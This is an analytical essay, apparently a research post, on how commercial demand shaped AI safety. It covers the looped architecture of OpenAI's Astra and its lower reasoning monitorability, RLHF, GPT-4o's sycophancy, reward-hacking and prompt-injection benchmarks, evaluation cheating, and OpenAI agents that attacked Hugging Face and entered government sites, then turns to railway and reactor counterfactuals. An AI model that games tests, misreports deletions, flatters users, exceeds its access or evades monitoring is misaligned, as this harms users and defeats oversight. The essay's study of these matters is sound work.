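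### OpenAI's explanation

Pachocki's statement about depth refers to the longest chain of calculations a model can do before it writes a token. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have the equivalent of at most 200. OpenAI could reach that limit with 200 separate layers or by looping through 50 layers four times. Pachocki did not say which method OpenAI used. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses some looping but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

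Pachocki also said that monitoring was becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He gave three reasons in an essay on 6 September. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. Second, models have become better at controlling their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training lets them solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

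Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's lead author, now works at OpenAI and agrees with Pachocki. He attributes the decline to greater intelligence, not to "architecture changes" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*). OpenAI also told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning (*AI models are becoming unknowable*).

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. That statement does not cover the shorter reasoning, which caused most of the fall in monitorability. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. Guan and colleagues warned in 2025 that making models larger might be enough to reduce monitorability, and OpenAI found that controllability rose with models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

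Raschka also doubts that looping made much difference. He compares two earlier OpenAI models with no reported looping, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna writes about 80% more tokens than Sol to perform similarly, yet few people worry that Sol is much harder to understand. A stronger model may write less because it has fewer mistakes to correct. Raschka thinks better training methods and data explain most of Astra's success.

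*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline was bigger than earlier trends would predict. It also notes that OpenAI's own research in March found that more reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas Astra's controllability rose during that training. Recurrent depth could explain some of this, but so could unintended training pressure on the reasoning or other changes that OpenAI has not described. One model's departure from a trend is not enough to determine which of these was responsible.

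The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because architecture is one source of capability. If looping lets Astra do more work before each token, it could both make the model more capable and shorten its reasoning. OpenAI could separate the effects by training a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data, with the same computation per token. If the looped model wrote less at the same accuracy, the architecture would be at least partly responsible. Neither side has cited such a comparison for Astra.

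If OpenAI were right, the outlook for safety would be worse, because companies could agree to stop using recurrent depth but are much less likely to agree to stop making models more capable.

### The fear that rivals will go further

Many critics are more concerned about later models than about Astra itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he did not know whether the technique made Astra significantly harder to monitor. According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, he worried that OpenAI could later increase the looping enough to make monitoring useless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might do so even if OpenAI didn't.

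Greenblatt compared the number of loops to a dial that a company could turn up under competitive pressure. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, another LessWrong post, explains why adding loops is easier than adding layers. A deeper ordinary model costs more to train, and its depth is fixed once training ends. Developers can train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with more. Geiping and colleagues trained theirs with an average of 32 loops and could run it with 64.

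However, more loops may not be worth the extra computation. According to the same post, later models have used fewer loops than the 32 in Geiping's. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model published by July 2026, uses two. Nanbeige's developers, who released a small looped model in July 2026, also settled on two because a third brought little benefit for the computation it required. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for much larger models, but if it does, the wish to save money will itself limit how far companies take the technique.

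If adding more loops does save money, the company keeps all of the saving but bears only part of the harm. It has a good commercial reason to be careful, because the extra loops make it harder to find faults in its own product. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects poor monitorability to become a major obstacle for responsible developers quite soon. But the public would also suffer if a badly monitored model caused serious damage, and the price customers pay doesn't reflect that risk.

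Korbak and Kokotajlo both want companies to agree on a common standard. OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but Gizmodo notes that OpenAI did not define the limit. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send regulators a report on each model's tests and safeguards. TNW notes that the report includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which would reveal less if models stopped writing out their reasoning.

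Joshua Achiam of OpenAI opposes building an industry-wide agreement around readable reasoning because he thinks the method is too fragile to rely on. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls readable reasoning the best tool available and says losing it would be a major tragedy. Achiam may be right about the long run, but that is a reason to develop replacements before giving up a method that still works.

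### Which links hold

Astra is strong evidence that companies control the means of research. OpenAI could privately choose the architecture of one of the world's most capable models. Outsiders learned about the architecture from a leak, and until the system card appeared, they had to judge its safety from a few sentences on social media.

The commercial incentive is also clear, since customers wanted lower bills and a more efficient model costs less to run. It is less clear that this incentive was the reason OpenAI used the technique. The Information's source said the technique improved performance, which a government laboratory with a fixed number of chips would want just as much. OpenAI also says it limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable, so cost was not its only concern. Better evidence of commercial influence would be internal documents that connect the design to prices,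 or a pattern in which companies with less cost-conscious customers avoid the technique.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the design is worse for safety than the alternatives. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but the relevant comparison is with an equally capable Astra that has no loops, and that model might write out just as little reasoning. Better behaviour could also make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose Sol misbehaves seriously in 100 of every million tasks and monitors miss 10% of cases, while Astra misbehaves in 50 and monitors miss 20%. Ten cases per million tasks would go unnoticed with either model. But developers need good monitoring to know how often a model misbehaves.

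Nobody has shown that the choice is hard to reverse. If looping made the reasoning less readable, going back to a standard design would become harder once rivals used many more loops and cut their prices, because a company that went back alone would lose customers. If greater capability caused the decline, changing the architecture would not restore readable reasoning, and OpenAI would have to find a new way to monitor its models or sell less capable ones.

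## Company decisions where safety helped or hurt sales

Some companies clearly won customers by making a model safer, or gave something up to do so. Those decisions are easier to interpret than OpenAI's choice of Astra's design, because outsiders can't see the reasons for that choice. The biggest commercial success was RLHF, which began as alignment research and made chat assistants good enough to sell.

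### How RLHF became a product

In 2017, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised until the network scored its movements highly. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

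OpenAI had no commercial product then. Five years later it had GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text but often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues used RLHF to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying the method to a full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

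The 2022 paper also shows where the interests of users and the public diverge. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, though it reversed this order for the final tests. The finished model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, and more when they asked it to be toxic. It followed instructions more closely in both cases, but this protected other people only when the user asked for respectful text.

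AI systems do most of the judging in the successor to this method. Pachocki writes that they usually evaluate a model's actions against written principles, and that this is now a core part of making assistants. He also calls the approach brittle, because it depends on whether training covered the situations a model later encounters.

### Whether RLHF sped up the race

Some people in AI safety regret the success of RLHF, a product of alignment research, because they think it helped create commercial pressure that now works against such research. They argue that ChatGPT would have been much less appealing without RLHF, and that ChatGPT's popularity brought in investors and pushed Google and others to hurry, leaving safety researchers less time.

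Christiano answered in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought companies could have made a usable assistant without RLHF, for example by training a model to imitate good answers. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He doubted that researchers could make progress on harder alignment problems before trying the basic solution.

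The 2022 experiments give his first point some support. Raters liked plain GPT-3 less than a model that had only learned to imitate good answers, and they liked the RLHF version best. So RLHF probably made chat assistants arrive sooner, but perhaps not by much. The earlier boom did harm if safety research mainly needs time, but it helped if the field needs capable models to study. Silva's count of safety papers did rise steeply soon after ChatGPT appeared.

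Pachocki's remark that alignment progress has been "very intertwined with general AI progress" counts against the idea that safety always puts a company at a disadvantage. But his examples, RLHF and the monitoring of written reasoning, are methods that worked at one company, which had concentrated on a few scalable directions. An alignment method that didn't fit those directions would have had little chance of being one of his examples.

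### When users preferred a flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company released it.

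This is one of the most direct public cases of demand harming safety, because users' ratings went straight into the training. The harm fell partly on the users themselves, who were poorly placed to recognize it when they gave their ratings. For example, someone with a poor business plan may rate an encouraging answer highly and lose their savings a year later, but the rating won't reflect that loss.

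Demand also helped end the episode, because public mockery of the model threatened OpenAI's reputation. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

The problem persists at other companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of Google's newest models, scores of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative tactics).

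### Two promises that gave way

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

Leike described the plan that month in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He wanted AI to do much of the alignment research. He expected machine learning in general to automate the design and running of experiments anyway. His team meant to concentrate on automating decisions about which experiments were worth running, for example to make progress in interpretability.

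Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and tripled its capacity each year, the team's 20 units would be 20% of the total at first, under 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

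The case fits the claim that work without customers gets less computing power when chips are scarce, but it also has a less commercial explanation. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, so the team had lost its most powerful supporter. A team at a government laboratory can also lose resources after a power struggle.

Anthropic's policy change is easier to connect to competition. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

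Kaplan's reason matches the models of a race between firms, in which a company that slows down alone loses its place without preventing the danger. His reason could be both sincere and convenient, since a pause would have lost Anthropic customers and investors. The old commitment had little effect on Anthropic's business while the dangerous models were years away, and Anthropic dropped it when it was closer to having to pause.

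In the same month, though, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department to lift its limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose a large customer over its principles, but a unilateral pause might have lost it most of its other customers as well.

### Costs that companies accepted

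In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of its new model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Moonshot lets anyone download the model, so it can't rely on blocking dangerous requests later. Leaving skills out of training is one of the few safeguards that a user can't simply switch off.

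The commercial sacrifice was probably small, since most customers don't want to attack anyone, although some security firms would have liked the stronger version. Oddly, Kimi K3.1 Pro is still vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, recounts Gray Swan's tests, which found a 64.7% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Because the main victims of such attacks are the model's own users, a company that responded only to its customers would have fixed that problem first.

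OpenAI's costs were larger. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its most advanced models and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI put the monitoring's compute overhead at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that figure applies to a whole training run, a run that would have cost $100 million now costs $120 million. The largest saving that the *SMELT* study found from recurrent depth, 18%, would barely offset the increase, bringing the cost down to about $98 million.

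Computing power was also scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes how heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan by 11 September. OpenAI was turning away paying customers, so any chip it used for monitoring could have earned money elsewhere.

Later that month OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains such models without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

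During the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Buyers of agents pay for persistence, because a person has to take over when an agent gives up. But an agent that keeps trying is also more likely to try something it shouldn't. OpenAI held back a feature with obvious commercial value, at least for a while.

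The cost of the training pause is harder to judge. Eleven days is short compared with training runs that last weeks or months, and if OpenAI used the idle chips to serve paying customers, it may have recovered part of the cost. The company was also under heavy outside pressure. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced the delay. Fear of regulation may have influenced the company as much as concern for customers did, or more.

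### Differences between competitors

Single decisions can mislead, so it helps to compare companies that sell similar products at the same time. If demand determined how safe a model is, companies selling to much the same businesses should have similarly safe models. Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that allows a rough test of this. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly.

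The benchmark covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
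| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking of the top models is uncertain, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4% and 63% is too large to be due to chance, so companies facing broadly the same demand have produced very different models.

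Much of the gap is between models from the same company. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Company values can't easily explain these differences. Newer methods probably explain part of them, and customer demand may explain some of the rest. Flash is Google's cheaper, faster line, and its buyers may care more about price than about careful behaviour.

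Anthropic might also have reduced cheating because its customers complained. The comparison therefore shows that demand does not determine the result, though demand may still influence it.

The ranking also changes with the problem. On prompt injection, two Gemini 4 models came first, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, and the Claude models were close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for a model from Nvidia. Google seems to have dealt with one danger to its customers much better than another, and demand that all the companies face doesn't obviously explain why.

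A model with a low score on this benchmark may still cheat often elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of hacking exercises cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI points out that a model can appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. Buyers who choose a model by its test scores may therefore reward cheating without knowing it.

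Customers encounter misbehaving AI agents in their own work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about them. A language model rated 79% of the complaints as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, so the collection can't show how common misbehaviour is. It does show that some buyers have a reason to look for a better-behaved model.

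Published comparisons could make that easier. In the earlier example, customers who couldn't tell the quick system from the careful one ended up with the quick one. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Those ties are a reason to want other testers to repeat OpenAI's first-place result, though they don't show that it is wrong. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

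### Safety work that would find a buyer anyway

AI safety donors have a practical reason to care which work companies will pay for. Suppose a company plans to buy $100 million of work on making its agents reliable, because any more wouldn't pay for itself. If a charity funds $10 million of the same work and publishes the results, the company can get the reliability it wanted for $90 million. Total safety work stays at $100 million, and the charity has in effect given the company $10 million. If the charity had instead funded safety work that no company would buy, the total would have risen to $110 million.

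If this argument is right, the neglected work in AI safety is probably the work that has no buyer. That could include research on aligning systems far more capable than today's, and ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an AI treaty. The Superalignment team, which had a four-year goal and no product, was working on the first of these when it ran short of computing power.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's new safeguards: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Visible failures thus create demand for safety. A charity that quietly prevents small failures may remove the pressure that would have made companies and governments act, and so leave the total amount of safety little changed.

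I don't need to be a cynic to see the logic, but it has limits.

Small failures hurt people too, and the early ones may not stay small. Companies also don't buy useful things as soon as they exist. Businesses had been taking payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this easy for programmers, only appeared in 2010. Because models change every few months, it may matter a great deal if a charity gets a safeguard into use a year before a company would have paid for it.

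In 2017, RLHF would have looked like research that no company would pay for. Five years later it was part of ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history. A funder in 2017 could not have reliably predicted which research companies would eventually pay for. This is easier to predict for research close to today's products, where a donor can ask whether a company is about to do the same work.

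The value of a safety project also depends on who does it, even when the title is the same. A company that wants fewer embarrassing incidents may be satisfied once a model stops misbehaving in tests, but a researcher worried about deception would want to know whether the model had only learned to hide the misbehavior. Company funding therefore only partly replaces charitable funding.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

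Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and their accounts of motive deserve the least trust because they can change with the audience. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Its announcement listed competitive advantage among the reasons, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. In 2026, Pachocki wrote that the main purpose had been to protect the reasoning from training pressure, and that stopping rivals from copying the model was secondary. Both accounts may be honest, since the decision served both purposes, but that also means it isn't evidence of which purpose OpenAI would have chosen if they had conflicted.

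Calls for restraint are weak evidence of a company's intentions until it acts on them. Pachocki, who runs research at OpenAI, wrote on 6 September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The company paused two weeks later, which makes his warning more credible than it looked at the time.

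OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such a rule would slow OpenAI's rivals too, so it would hurt the company's competitive position less than pausing alone would, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

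Admissions against a company's interest are more convincing. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by explaining that its users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Leike's complaint about computing power also carried some risk for him, although he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

The choice of cases can mislead even when every account is accurate. Suppose a company faces 100 conflicts between safety and sales and chooses sales in 90. If it announces all ten decisions that favored safety and only one of the others leaks, outsiders will see it choose safety in ten of eleven cases. Journalists create the opposite bias when they report the promises companies break and ignore the ones they keep.

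## How historians judge counterfactual claims, and what follows for AI

The argument that commercial demand steered AI research away from safety depends on a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would have happened if some past event or condition had been different. It implies that with less demand, or different buyers, the research would have gone in a safer direction. Even a company that describes its motives honestly might not know what it would have built for different customers.

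### Why some historians distrust "what if"

Historians have made counterfactual claims for more than two thousand years. Herodotus thought the Persians would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had lost the Battle of Salamis. *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) begins with Tacitus, who wondered what the Roman general Germanicus would have achieved as emperor.

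Levy (2015) explains in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that nearly every causal statement implies a counterfactual. If slavery caused the American Civil War, then without slavery the war probably would not have happened. The exception is a claim that something was enough to produce a result. A bullet may be enough to kill a man who would otherwise have died of poisoning. Commercial demand could similarly have been enough to produce today's AI methods, even if the returns to scale would have produced them anyway.

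Some historians still reject counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". Carr objected that writers choose the turning point arbitrarily, speculate freely about what came next, and reach the conclusion they wanted. Levy concedes that people who stress chance and people who stress large social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same event. With AI, likewise, a critic of technology companies can easily imagine a public programme that chose wisely, and an admirer can imagine one that built the same models ten years later.

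A historian who writes about causes relies on counterfactuals, and leaving them unstated means nobody can check them. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely, and Levy cites evidence that imagining other outcomes reduces this tendency.

### Tests for a good counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for separating careful counterfactuals from idle speculation. The philosopher Virmajoki (2020) examines all six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* and disagrees with parts of several.

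A counterfactual claim is hard to judge unless it is clear what would have been different. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. The answer depends on why there was none: if his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. "Without commercial demand" is unclear in the same way, because it could mean that governments spent the money instead or that nobody did.

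**The conditions in a counterfactual should fit together.** A world that can build motorcycles can also build cars, so someone who argues that everyone would have commuted by motorcycle if there were no cars also needs to explain why nobody built cars.

Historians prefer counterfactuals that require the smallest rewriting of history. A few hundred different votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, and little else about the world would have to change. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would need a different Russian history for decades beforehand, so nobody can say what else would have been different. Levy adds that it is not a small change to imagine leaders choosing an option whose drawbacks they had judged too great. So if we suppose that AI companies picked a safer but less profitable method, we also have to change whatever made it less profitable.

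**Fit with theory and with statistics.** A driver who died after hitting a wall at 100 kilometres an hour would probably have survived at 40. This claim meets both criteria, because physics explains it and accident records show how often drivers survive at each speed. Levy notes that students of international politics have few laws this reliable. AI researchers have scaling laws, which are better than most historians can hope for, but they describe only methods that people have already scaled up.

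**Testable implications.** The principle behind a counterfactual should also hold in cases that really happened. If I say that catching the earlier bus would have got me there on time, you can check how long that bus usually takes. Similarly, if customers push companies towards designs that are hard to inspect, laboratories without customers should choose easily inspected designs more often.

Levy also warns that long chains of events are unreliable, since ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening, and that history may return to its old course after a change. The Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often said to have caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along.

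Virmajoki objects to applying the smallest-rewriting rule to every counterfactual, because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, as when physicists ask what would happen to the tides without the moon. That seems right, but such changes are much harder to evaluate because there are fewer real cases to compare them with.

### Robert Fogel's America without railways

The best-known attempt to put a number on a technological counterfactual is Robert Fogel's 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. Most historians had assumed that the American economy could not have grown as it did without railways. Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the goods of 1890 without them. He called the answer the social saving:

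social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton with them) × tons moved

If railways carried 10 million tons at $8 a ton and the next-best method cost $10, the social saving would be $20 million.

Fogel began with the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from ten Midwestern markets to nearly 200 areas in the East and South. He sampled 30 of the 825 possible routes between pairs of cities and compared rail and water charges. Boats were often cheaper per ton, so he added the costs that their prices left out, such as lost cargo, extra wagon journeys, slow delivery, and canals that froze in winter. The social saving came to 0.6% of national output. Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book, admired the method but faulted Fogel for proposing a mathematical model to find the cheapest set of routes and then assuming the solution instead of solving it.

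Local trade was a harder case because many farms were too far from a river or canal for wagons to be worth using. Fogel estimated how much farmland would have gone out of use without railways, and then asked which canals people would have built to save it. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) describes how Fogel studied the terrain like a canal engineer and planned 37 new canals totalling 5,000 miles. With these canals and better roads, the saving on local farm trade was about 1% of output. Fogel then roughly extended his results to all other freight, but not to passengers. Even on the assumptions most favourable to railways, the total saving was no more than 4.7% of output in 1890.

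In Davis's summary, Americans without railways would have reached the income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March that year. That three-month delay fits only the smallest of Fogel's figures. If the economy was growing by 4% a year, a loss of 4.7% would have taken a little over a year to make up. Either delay is far shorter than most people expected.

A technology's estimated benefit depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the railways' social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) concludes from this that when one technology replaces another, we learn that the new one had an advantage but not how big it was. Likewise, we can't infer from the transformer's success how much worse the second-best architecture would have been.

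### Sixty years of objections

The philosopher Jon Elster objected that Fogel's conditions were inconsistent. Fogel had suggested that without railways, inventors might have developed the car sooner, but a society able to build cars could also have built trains. Virmajoki replies that we can remove railways and leave everything else as it was, including what we know about how economies work, without needing a history in which nobody could invent them. This reply works for the canal calculation, which needs no new inventions, but not for the suggestion that cars would have come sooner.

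Other objections concern the size of the estimate. Fogel assumed that people would have shipped the same amount of goods at any price. They would have shipped less at higher prices, so his method overstates the loss. Correcting for this would cut his figure for farm goods by 28%. Paul David argued that the true loss was larger, perhaps ten times larger, because cheap transport let firms grow and large firms had lower costs. Leunig criticizes David for naming no such industries, but offers the mail-order company Sears as an example. By 1897 Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and canals could not have served its customers quickly or reliably.

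*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) uses county records from the Census of Manufactures to estimate a further loss. On average, American manufacturers spent only about $80 on materials, labour and capital for every $100 of goods they sold, which suggests that they were producing too little. When such a manufacturer closes, the country loses $100 of goods for every $80 of resources freed for other uses. Railways encouraged manufacturers to expand by bringing them closer to their markets. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing this expansion would have made the economy 5.5% less productive in 1890, on top of a 2.7% loss that they take from Fogel. If fewer immigrants had come because there were no railways, the loss would have been 27%. They also find that Fogel's extra canals would have made up for only a small part of the loss.

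Fogel himself chose the canals in his counterfactual. In *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, Swisher instead models where profit-seeking builders would have put canals between 1830 and 1861 if railways could not be built.

After sixty years of work, the estimates still range from under 5% to 27%, even though economists had good records of what both canals and railways charged. Nobody has comparable records for the AI methods that lost, which have been tried only on a small scale. A claim that some neglected method would have done nearly as well as the transformer therefore has much less evidence behind it than Fogel's similar claim about canals.

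### How the Navy chose a reactor for everyone

The railways Fogel studied were probably better than canals for nearly everyone. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to the worry about AI, because its first customer wanted something different from what the public later needed.

A reactor needs a fluid to carry heat away from its core, and most designs also need a material that slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores.

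In a 1990 article, the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy adopted them early. The Navy wanted a compact, dependable reactor for submarines. It tried light water in its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, and liquid sodium in its second, the *Seawolf*, but the sodium system leaked and the Navy replaced it. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's engineers adapted a reactor they had designed for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

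Subsidies increased the lead of light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium. The government could supply it from plants built to make weapons, and it also offered loans and fuel guarantees to European buyers. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete power stations at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, much as the owner of a technology might pay early users to profit from later ones. Engineers learned from every station, which made the next one less risky for a buyer. In Cowan's account, light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969, and light-water reactors now provide more than four-fifths of the world's nuclear capacity.

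### Whether the other reactors were better

The evidence is much less clear than *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) implies when it asserts that light water reactors blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". Cowan's abstract makes the weaker claim that experts considered light water inferior.

Gas-cooled, heavy-water and light-water reactors are each safer in some accidents and more dangerous in others. The graphite core of a gas-cooled reactor absorbs a lot of heat, so operators usually have more time to react if the cooling fails. The light-water reactor cores at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 melted after losing their cooling. But hot graphite can burn in air, as it did at Windscale in England in 1957. Canada's heavy-water reactors hold a large reserve of cool water, but their chain reaction speeds up if the coolant boils, while in a light-water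 reactor it slows down.

The cost evidence is also mixed. Canada's reactors ran well for decades, and several countries bought them, so at least one rival was workable. Britain stayed with gas cooling and had serious problems. Its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first supplied electricity in 1983. An American gas-cooled reactor at Fort St Vrain in Colorado was out of service for most of its short life. Cowan's defenders can reply that nobody got to improve these designs over a hundred stations, which is David's point about comparing whole paths. That may be correct, but the same reply could excuse almost any failure of a losing technology.

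The reactor case therefore supports the claim that an early buyer can entrench a design, but it does not establish that a much better one was available. Puffert recalls David's 1987 argument that path dependence can matter because a market may settle on one option before anyone knows what each is worth. That describes the reactor case better than the idea that people ignored a superior machine.

### What carries over to AI

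The Navy cared about safety, since its own sailors lived beside the reactor, but it needed safety at a small scale. Just after it shuts down, a reactor still gives off about 6% of its full heat. That is about 4 megawatts for a submarine reactor that produces 70 megawatts of heat, and 180 megawatts for a power station that produces 3,000. The larger amount is much harder to remove if the pumps stop. The move to power stations also changed who was at risk, from a trained crew at sea to families who lived nearby and had never chosen the design.

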